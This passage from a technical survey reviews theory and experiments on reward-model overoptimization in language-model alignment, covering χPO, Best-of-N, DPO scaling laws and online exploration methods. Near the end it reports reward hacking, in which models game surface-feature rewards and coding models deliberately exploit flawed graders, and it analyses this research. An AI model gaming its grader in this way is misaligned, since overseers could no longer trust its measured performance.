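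Huang, Block and colleagues prove that, with enough samples, the regret bound for χPO carries over, including its trade-off between bias and overoptimization. At the best β, about ε/√C(G), the regret is at most of order √C(G)·ε, which matches the lower bound. For C(G) = 4 and ε = 0.01, this takes about 200 samples times a logarithmic factor. They also prove that any algorithm reaching the optimal rate needs on the order of 1/ε samples.

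They call the algorithm "scaling-monotonic", which is a weaker property than the name suggests. For a fixed β, the algorithm's bound holds however large N gets, whereas the bound for Best-of-N eventually becomes useless. But they note that accuracy can still fall as N rises if the algorithm starts out better than its bound. The property also doesn't help anyone choose β, which is as hard here as it was for χPO.

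### The experiments with 8,192 samples

The main tests used grade-school math problems (GSM8K), harder competition problems (MATH), and college math and chemistry questions from the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU. For each prompt, Huang, Block and colleagues generated about 20,000 answers with small open models such as Phi-3-Mini and Mistral-7B, then drew repeated subsamples from them. They scored the answers with four existing reward models, ranging from the 1.4-billion-parameter OASST to ArmoRM, which is based on an eight-billion-parameter model and comes from a paper Xie co-wrote.

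The table compares InferenceTimePessimism (ITP) at its best β with Best-of-N (BoN) at N = 8,192. The figures are percentage changes from the reference policy's accuracy, so +10 would mean a rise from 50% to 55%.

| Policy and task | OASST: ITP | OASST: BoN | ArmoRM: ITP | ArmoRM: BoN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini, GSM8K | +0.87 ± 0.94 | −5.61 ± 1.13 | +12.44 ± 0.88 | +13.12 ± 0.96 |
| Phi-3-Mini, MATH | +3.41 ± 3.84 | +3.32 ± 3.98 | +26.72 ± 3.98 | +21.72 ± 4.19 |
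| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | +4.15 ± 1.77 | −12.10 ± 1.96 | +53.19 ± 1.77 | +63.69 ± 1.76 |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | +10.32 ± 6.51 | −20.13 ± 8.26 | +91.41 ± 9.42 | +102.10 ± 10.32 |

With the weak reward model, Best-of-N often made answers worse than no selection at all, and pessimism prevented this. With ArmoRM, Best-of-N did little such harm. Many of the differences are within the noise, but on GSM8K with Mistral-7B, pessimism clearly missed some of the available gain. For one GSM8K prompt, Huang, Block and colleagues found that ArmoRM's highest score for a wrong answer was below its highest score for a correct one. Best-of-N then always selects a correct answer if N is large enough, and they acknowledge that their method can be too conservative in such cases.

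The comparison also gives pessimism an advantage, because they tuned β but deliberately fixed N at a large value. They report that Best-of-N with a well-chosen N performs about as well as their method, and they attribute this to the tasks, in which an answer is either right or wrong. If the reference policy is right a tenth of the time, sampling until a correct answer appears multiplies the probability of every correct answer by 10. The average and largest ratios are therefore the same, and tuned Best-of-N should be nearly optimal in this case, according to the theory. They expect pessimism to have a larger advantage under finer grading, such as judging a whole proof instead of only its final answer. Their one test without right-or-wrong grading, on 128 AlpacaEval prompts, was too noisy to separate the methods. So the experiments show that pessimism protects against a badly chosen N, but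 hardly test whether it beats Best-of-N with a well-chosen N.

### Is it enough to tune N?

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, published that June, propose finding the best N directly. They replace each score by its percentile u among the reference policy's answers. The percentile of the answer that Best-of-N selects has density N·u^(N−1), so if t(u) is the average true reward at percentile u, the expected true reward is

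the integral from 0 to 1 of t(u) · N·u^(N−1) du.

Their algorithm, HedgeTune, finds the N at which the derivative of this expression is zero. If the true reward equals the percentile up to 0.95 and is zero above it, the expected reward peaks at 0.62 for N = 4 and falls to 0.07 by N = 50. HedgeTune can also tune Soft Best-of-N, which picks one of the N samples at random, with higher-scoring samples more likely to be chosen.

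Khalaf and colleagues justify the search with a theorem that the expected true reward has at most one turning point as N grows. They state it for any bounded true reward, but it needs a further condition, such as t(u) also having at most one turning point. Suppose answers between the 50th and 90th percentiles have a true reward of 1, as do those in the top 0.01%, and all others have a true reward of 0. The expected reward rises from 0.40 at N = 1 to 0.60 at N = 3, falls to 0.01 at N = 50, and approaches 1 when N is in the tens of thousands. A search for a zero derivative could then stop at the minimum.

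In a synthetic test with 60,000 answers to one prompt, they made the reward model wrong about only the top 5%. From about N = 50 onward, Soft Best-of-N with a tuned temperature achieved about 10% more true reward than plain Best-of-N. They criticize existing remedies, including the rejection sampling in InferenceTimePessimism, for needing extra samples or estimates. But HedgeTune needs true rewards for a sample of answers for calibration, and developers who rely on a reward model tend to lack these. The best β in the experiments above was also chosen by comparing results on the true measure, so neither method has yet been shown to work without such data.

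Block, who co-wrote the 2025 paper, has since questioned its use of average true reward to judge success. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) instead use the win rate, the probability that the selected answer is truly better than a fresh one from the reference policy. They measure the reward model's error by how often it misorders two reference answers. By these measures, Best-of-N with a tuned N is optimal up to a logarithm. The cases where it did badly before depend on rare answers with very high rewards, and missing those lowers the average reward a lot but hardly changes the win rate. Sriraman and Block also observe that in the 2025 experiments a tuned Best-of-N mostly beat the χ² method, either in accuracy or in the number of samples needed.

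Too large an N still causes overoptimization under this measure. Their remedy is to draw N answers, keep the N/M with the highest scores, and return one of those at random. No answer's probability can then rise by much more than a factor of M, so the bound doesn't get worse as N grows. They prove that the χ² method's regret can exceed this rule's by an arbitrarily large factor, even with the best β. This result counts against χ² in particular, but not against limiting how far selection moves from the reference policy. Win rate is also a debatable measure, because it counts a slightly worse answer and a disastrous one as the same loss, which makes it a poor fit where rare disasters are the main concern.

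### Choosing between optimism and pessimism for each prompt

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, argue that no fixed degree of pessimism suits every prompt. Optimism here means trusting high scores, as Best-of-N does. If many answers score close to the maximum, which they call a heavy tail, they recommend pessimism, since aggressive selection adds more distortion than it gains. If high-scoring answers are very rare, a light tail, they recommend optimism, because a cautious rule would seldom return one. (This differs from the heavy-tailed reward *errors* in *Catastrophic Goodhart*.)

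Their method estimates the heaviness of the tail, κ, from about the √N highest scores for the prompt. It then sets

α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀),

where κ₀ is the median κ across prompts. The regularizer is the Tsallis divergence, a family that becomes KL as α approaches 1 and χ² at α = 2. In tests on GSM8K, MMLU and MATH with N up to 1,024, Best-of-N eventually overoptimized and InferenceTimePessimism stopped improving early. Hsu and colleagues report that Best-of-Tails reached a higher true reward than InferenceTimePessimism without the later decline.

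The early plateau may be partly due to how they define the pessimistic baseline. Their formula makes an answer's weight proportional to its score and leaves out the threshold λ. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average score is then 0.67 however strong the penalty is. With the threshold, the average is 0.97 at β = 0.005. If the experiments used the formula as written, they understate how well InferenceTimePessimism can perform.

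The estimate of κ uses only the reward model's scores, so it can't distinguish rare high-scoring answers that are excellent from those that are overrated. Hsu and colleagues mention other limits, including noisy estimates below about 50 samples and a heuristic formula for α.

### A case in which pessimism can't choose

The work so far takes a reward model as given. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, August 2026) starts from labeled data instead. Every answer is either good or bad. For each training prompt, the learner sees several answers from the reference policy and is told which are good. It then has to pick a good answer from a new set, which is large enough to contain at least one with high probability. Pessimism here means keeping every reward function that fits the labels and accepts at least one of the new candidates, then choosing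 an answer that all of these functions accept.

In one of their examples, this always picks a good answer. The possible answers are numbered, and for each prompt the answers up to some unknown cutoff are good. On a new prompt the cutoff could be anywhere, but at least one candidate is good, so the lowest-numbered candidate must be good. A learner that commits to labeling each answer good or bad before seeing the candidates has to guess the cutoff, and will often guess wrong.

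In another example there are only two possible answers, A and B. On every prompt but one, A is good and B may be good or bad. On the exceptional prompt, B is good and A may be good or bad. The learner doesn't know which prompt is the exception. When it gets a new prompt with both answers among the candidates, that prompt could be the exception unless the training data have already revealed which one is. Neither answer is then good under every reward function consistent with the data, so the pessimistic rule has nothing to return. But a learner that always chose A would be wrong on at most one prompt.

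Hanneke and colleagues use a tournament instead. They train a comparator to tell the good answer from the bad one in a pair, run it on every pair of candidates, and return the answer with the most wins. They prove that this succeeds whenever any method can, given enough data.

The example doesn't contradict the guarantee for InferenceTimePessimism, which assumes that the reward model has a small average error on the given prompt. Suppose the reference policy writes A and B equally often, and the reward model scores A correctly but not B. Then ε is about 0.7, and C is 2 for the policy that always answers A. This makes √C·ε equal to 1, so the bound gives no guarantee even though choosing A is correct.

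The example also depends on applying pessimism to each answer separately, which Xie and co-authors objected to in 2021. They recommended scoring a whole policy under one reward function at a time. Under any one reward function, the policy of choosing A whenever it is available fails on at most one prompt, so its lowest possible average reward is high unless that prompt is common. A common prompt would probably have appeared in the training data.

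## Do measured curves of overoptimization fit the coverage explanation?

The theorems so far bound how badly a policy can do when the data cover its responses poorly. They don't predict how fast quality falls in a real training run, and measuring that takes many human judgments. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided that expense by using a large reward model in place of human judges.

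### The gold-reward experiments

The stand-in is a six-billion-parameter "gold" reward model whose scores count as the true reward. Gao and colleagues used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the labels. They then optimized a policy against a proxy, by Best-of-N or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score.

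They express the policy's distance from its starting point as d, the square root of the KL divergence. For Best-of-N, the KL divergence is about log N − 1. With fitted constants a and b, the gold reward follows

Best-of-N: d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d).

Under Best-of-N, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls to zero at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning, it falls to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Gao and colleagues chose the Best-of-N formula after seeing results up to N = 1,000, and the formula then correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000.

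Several of their findings fit the coverage account. Training for four passes over the same comparisons gave no better gold score than one pass, but using four times as many comparisons helped substantially. Weak evidence also indicated that proxies with equal validation loss withstand optimization equally well, whatever their size and amount of data. The √C·ε bound suggests the same, since size and data affect it only through ε. A six-billion-parameter policy also peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a 1.2-billion-parameter one, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

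The result on the KL penalty matters most for χPO. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty in reinforcement learning, a stronger penalty did not raise the gold score at a given distance from the initial policy. It made training settle earlier, much as early stopping would. They warn that this may depend on their training settings. The result supports Huang and colleagues' complaint that KL regularization does little against overoptimization. But a χ² penalty might also be mainly a safer way of stopping early. χPO's best win rate on summaries was within the noise of DPO's, as one would expect in that case.

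KL divergence is also a poor measure for comparing methods. Reinforcement learning produces far more KL divergence than Best-of-N for the same change in reward, partly because a policy can change in ways unrelated to reward. The coverage coefficient has the same problem, since harmless changes of wording raise it too.

### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found similar curves for DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the TL;DR summaries, using seven penalty strengths, and had GPT-4 judge the results. Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With weak penalties, most runs peaked within the first quarter of a single pass through the data. The smallest model overoptimized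 almost immediately, while the largest hardly did so under IPO.

Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fits these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But their Best-of-N formula, a quadratic in d, fits about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence for a rise and fall in win rate than for any particular equation.

The measured curves also complicate one piece of evidence against DPO, that training lowers the probability of preferred responses. Win rates at first improved as these probabilities fell and only later declined, so falling probabilities are not in themselves a sign of overoptimization.

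Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to how little the comparisons constrain the policy. Suppose there are three possible responses, A, B and C, and the data contain two comparisons, one in which A beat B and one in which B beat A. DPO's loss is lowest whenever the policy multiplies the reference probabilities of A and B by the same factor. A policy that almost always gives C, which nobody has judged, can therefore reach the lowest loss.

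χPO's link function doesn't break the tie, because its loss also involves only A and B. What limits C is the further assumption that the rewards implied by the policy have a bounded range. Say the reference policy gives C 0.1% of the time, β is 0.1, and implied rewards can differ by at most 1. The probability of C can then reach about 96% under DPO but only 0.9% under χPO.

### How much optimization the data can support

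Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curves change with the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the true rewards of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the gain over the reference policy is at most

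σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant. The learner knows nothing about the rest, so it can do no better than pick the best of those 2pM, and the highest of m normal draws lies about σ√(2 log m) above the average. A KL divergence much beyond log(pM) therefore gains nothing.

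In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter gold model labeled up to 300,000 pairs, and the proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. Aouad and colleagues recorded the highest gold reward that Best-of-N reached on 128 new prompts, with N up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy with noise-free labels, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0% for a line in log M and 80.3% for a line in √M. These results don't distinguish between the two logarithmic rules, but √(log M) fit significantly better for larger proxies with noise-free labels. Both rules imply steeply diminishing returns. In the theoretical bound, doubling the maximum gain from data requires raising the number of relevant responses to the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion.

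The theory of Aouad and colleagues predicts a plateau, whereas the curves of Gao and colleagues turn down, because the reward models differ. The proxy in the proof by Aouad and colleagues scores each response at its expected true reward given the data, so a response unlike anything in the data gets only an average score. Maximizing this proxy can't reduce the true reward on average, even without pessimism. Real reward models extrapolate to such responses, sometimes wrongly. This is consistent with the claim by Huang and colleagues that current methods waste information, but it suggests better-calibrated reward models as an alternative to pessimistic policies. However, computing the ideal scores requires knowing how true rewards are distributed, and pessimism is meant for cases where this is unknown.

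The experiment is a limited test of coverage. Aouad and colleagues increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the experiment measures how well preferences carry over from one prompt to another. It gives little information about how densely the data need to cover the responses to a single prompt.

### Why the bound is so much steeper than the curve

For Best-of-N, the overoptimization term √N·ε in the regret bound grows exponentially with KL divergence, because N is about e^(KL+1). In the fitted curve, the term that lowers the gold reward is b·KL, which grows only linearly. Between N = 1,000 and N = 60,000, the theoretical term grows by a factor of 7.7, while the fitted term grows by a factor of 1.7.

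The two are compatible because the bound has to hold for the worst reward model with a given average error, one that concentrates its mistakes on the answers that selection favors. Huang, Block and colleagues prove that such cases exist, but trained reward models may not resemble them. They also acknowledge that mean squared error may not be the tightest measure of a reward model's quality, so their bounds may be conservative. If the errors were independent normal draws with standard deviation ε, the largest of 60,000 would be about 4.3ε, while the bound allows for 245ε.

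However, independent normal errors cannot explain the measured curves. Gao and colleagues prove that if errors are normal and independent of a normally distributed true reward, selecting for a higher proxy score always raises the expected true reward. For example, if the variance of the errors is a quarter of the variance of the true reward, each additional point of proxy score raises the expected true reward by 0.8 points. For the true reward to fall, the errors must behave differently among the highest-scoring responses. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses that are unlike the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy may have learned that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it stops helping. This is the coverage explanation, but they infer it from the shape of the curves rather than from direct measurements of the errors.

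Each approach also supplies something the other lacks. A developer can use a fitted curve to estimate where a run will peak, which no worst-case bound can do. But the curve describes one optimization method with one kind of reward model, so it can't show whether another method would have avoided the decline.

### Other causes of overoptimization

The √C·ε inequality holds regardless of why the reward model is wrong, so it can be correct even when poor coverage isn't the underlying cause. The cause matters because it determines whether more comparisons or more pessimism would help.

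Overoptimization may also occur because the reward model is too simple to express the true reward. Huang and colleagues exclude this cause by assuming that the policy class contains the optimal regularized policy, which in their setting means that the reward class contains the true reward. The smaller proxies in the gold-reward experiments probably violate this assumption. Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward declined more slowly with larger proxies trained on the same 90,000 comparisons, so coverage can't be the only factor. Part of the improvement may come from larger networks generalizing better from the same data, and the experiment doesn't separate this effect from that of their greater capacity.

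Biased labels are harder to detect. χPO's guarantee defines the true reward as whatever explains people's choices under the Bradley–Terry model. If people reliably prefer long answers to correct ones, length becomes part of the "true" reward, and the theorem guarantees good performance on the wrong goal. The gold-reward experiments can't detect this bias either, because the gold model both supplies the labels and scores the outcome. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. Rafailov and colleagues used human labels and GPT-4 as the judge, but disagreement between people and GPT-4 could account for part of the decline. Performance still rose and then fell when they corrected DPO for length, so a bias towards length doesn't fully explain the pattern.

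χPO's assumption of bounded rewards, which excludes heavy-tailed errors, was reasonable for the reward models of the time, to judge by the experiments in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. The scores that Starling, a seven-billion-parameter reward model, gave to 16,000 texts written by a Llama model looked roughly normal. An adversarial search did find a text scoring 1.9 points above average. But it was so improbable that a policy producing it 1% of the time would gain about 0.02 points at a KL divergence of more than 13. More recently, Aouad and colleagues examined their 70-billion-parameter gold model's scores on four prompts, and all four distributions leaned towards unusually low scores, not unusually high ones. Neither test measures errors directly, and light-tailed scores only suggest light-tailed errors.

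χPO's theorem assumes a reward learned from comparisons, so it does not cover rewards computed by a program. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model trained on a reward for surface features such as citations and legal jargon. Over the second half of training, the proxy reward averaged 1.02 and the true reward 0.03. The correlation between them stayed near zero, which suggests that the proxy tracked the true reward poorly even on ordinary responses. In the bound's terms, ε was large from the start, and better coverage would not have reduced it.

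Coding models can also exploit a flawed grader deliberately. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) studied an environment where reward hacking appeared only above a certain model scale, and only in models that showed a measurable grasp of the gap between the grader and the real task. This differs from the gold-reward experiments, where the larger policy overoptimized no more than the smaller one. Gao and colleagues had warned that their formulas might fail for models able to manipulate the proxy. A χ² penalty could still limit such exploits if the reference policy rarely writes them, but not if it writes them often, because the penalty is zero for a policy that copies the reference.

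### Collecting data where coverage is missing

The scaling studies support using larger reward models, collecting more comparisons and stopping before the peak. Gao and colleagues also estimate the benefit of collecting fresh labels during training. If a developer retrains the reward model at k equal intervals, and a and b stay the same, the final gold reward rises by b·d·log k. This makes the peak gain k times as high. The gain can't keep growing with k indefinitely, and Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail when the intervals become too short.

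Xie's work on online learning concerns which new data to collect. *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2022) starts from a property of the task called coverability. To measure it, take the largest ratio between how often any policy reaches a situation and how often that situation appears in the data. The coverability coefficient is the smallest that this largest ratio can be under any data distribution. For a learner choosing among ten policies, it is at most 10, because an even mixture of their data contains every situation at least a tenth as often as any one of them reaches it. It can also be small in a video game with a huge number of possible screens, if a few hidden states determine what happens.

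They prove that the learner doesn't need to know this ideal distribution. If the class of value functions satisfies completeness, an existing algorithm called GOLF has total regret over T rounds on the order of √(C_cov · T), ignoring logarithms and task length. The average regret therefore halves each time the number of rounds quadruples. Like Xie's pessimistic algorithm of 2021, GOLF keeps the value functions whose Bellman error on the data is small. But GOLF acts on the function that predicts the highest value, while the earlier algorithm judged each policy by the function that assigned it the lowest value. If GOLF's prediction is too high, acting on it yields data that help expose the error.

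Xie and colleagues prove that the offline standard of single-policy concentrability doesn't carry over to online learning, where the existence of data covering one good policy is not enough for efficient learning. Such data always exist in principle, because the best policy's own behavior covers that policy perfectly, but their existence doesn't make the policy easier to find.

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) apply optimism to language models in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*. The usual online version of DPO samples responses from the current policy, obtains new labels and refits. Xie and colleagues prove that this method can fail if the reference policy rarely gives the best response, because the learner may never see that response. In their example with two responses and β = 0.01, with constant probability, every policy in the first 134,000 rounds falls at least 1/8 short of the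 best penalized reward.

Their algorithm, XPO, compares one response from the current policy with one from the reference policy in each round. It adds a term to DPO's loss that lowers the probability of the reference policy's responses. This is optimistic because of DPO's identity r = β log z + β log Z, where β log Z is the highest penalized reward achievable under the reward that the policy implies. Comparisons don't determine the overall level of r, so one can set its average over reference responses to zero. Then β log Z equals −β times the average of log z over those responses, so giving them lower probabilities implies a higher achievable reward.

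XPO provably reaches a nearly optimal penalized reward even when the reference policy covers good responses poorly, provided the task satisfies an exploration condition. In a preliminary experiment, XPO used significantly less preference data to match versions of DPO that don't explore deliberately. But it relies on trustworthy new labels. If the judge is biased or the grader is flawed, searching for promising but uncertain responses could find the flaws faster.

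Sampling from the current policy does not by itself provide new judgments. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, which Xie co-wrote, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) compared training methods on small decision problems, synthetic language tasks and two standard preference datasets. Methods that sample fresh responses, or that explicitly push down the probability of bad ones, generally did better than methods that only imitate preferred responses. But a reward model fitted to the original comparisons scored the fresh samples, so the advantage came from better optimization, not from new information about people's preferences.

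Fresh samples helped most when the best responses were unlikely under the reference policy. If the reference policy also generated the responses being compared, the coverage argument gives the least reason to trust the reward model on those best responses. Tajwar and colleagues also consider preference data skewed away from the reference policy. With such data, the reward model may be reliable on responses that the reference policy rarely produces.

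Huang and colleagues cite the success of online methods, which collect new feedback, as support for the coverage explanation. New labels for the current policy's responses fill gaps in the data, but they would also help a reward model that is too simple to be accurate everywhere, because it could be refitted to the responses that matter at each stage. So an improvement from online training doesn't establish which of the two problems the new labels solved.
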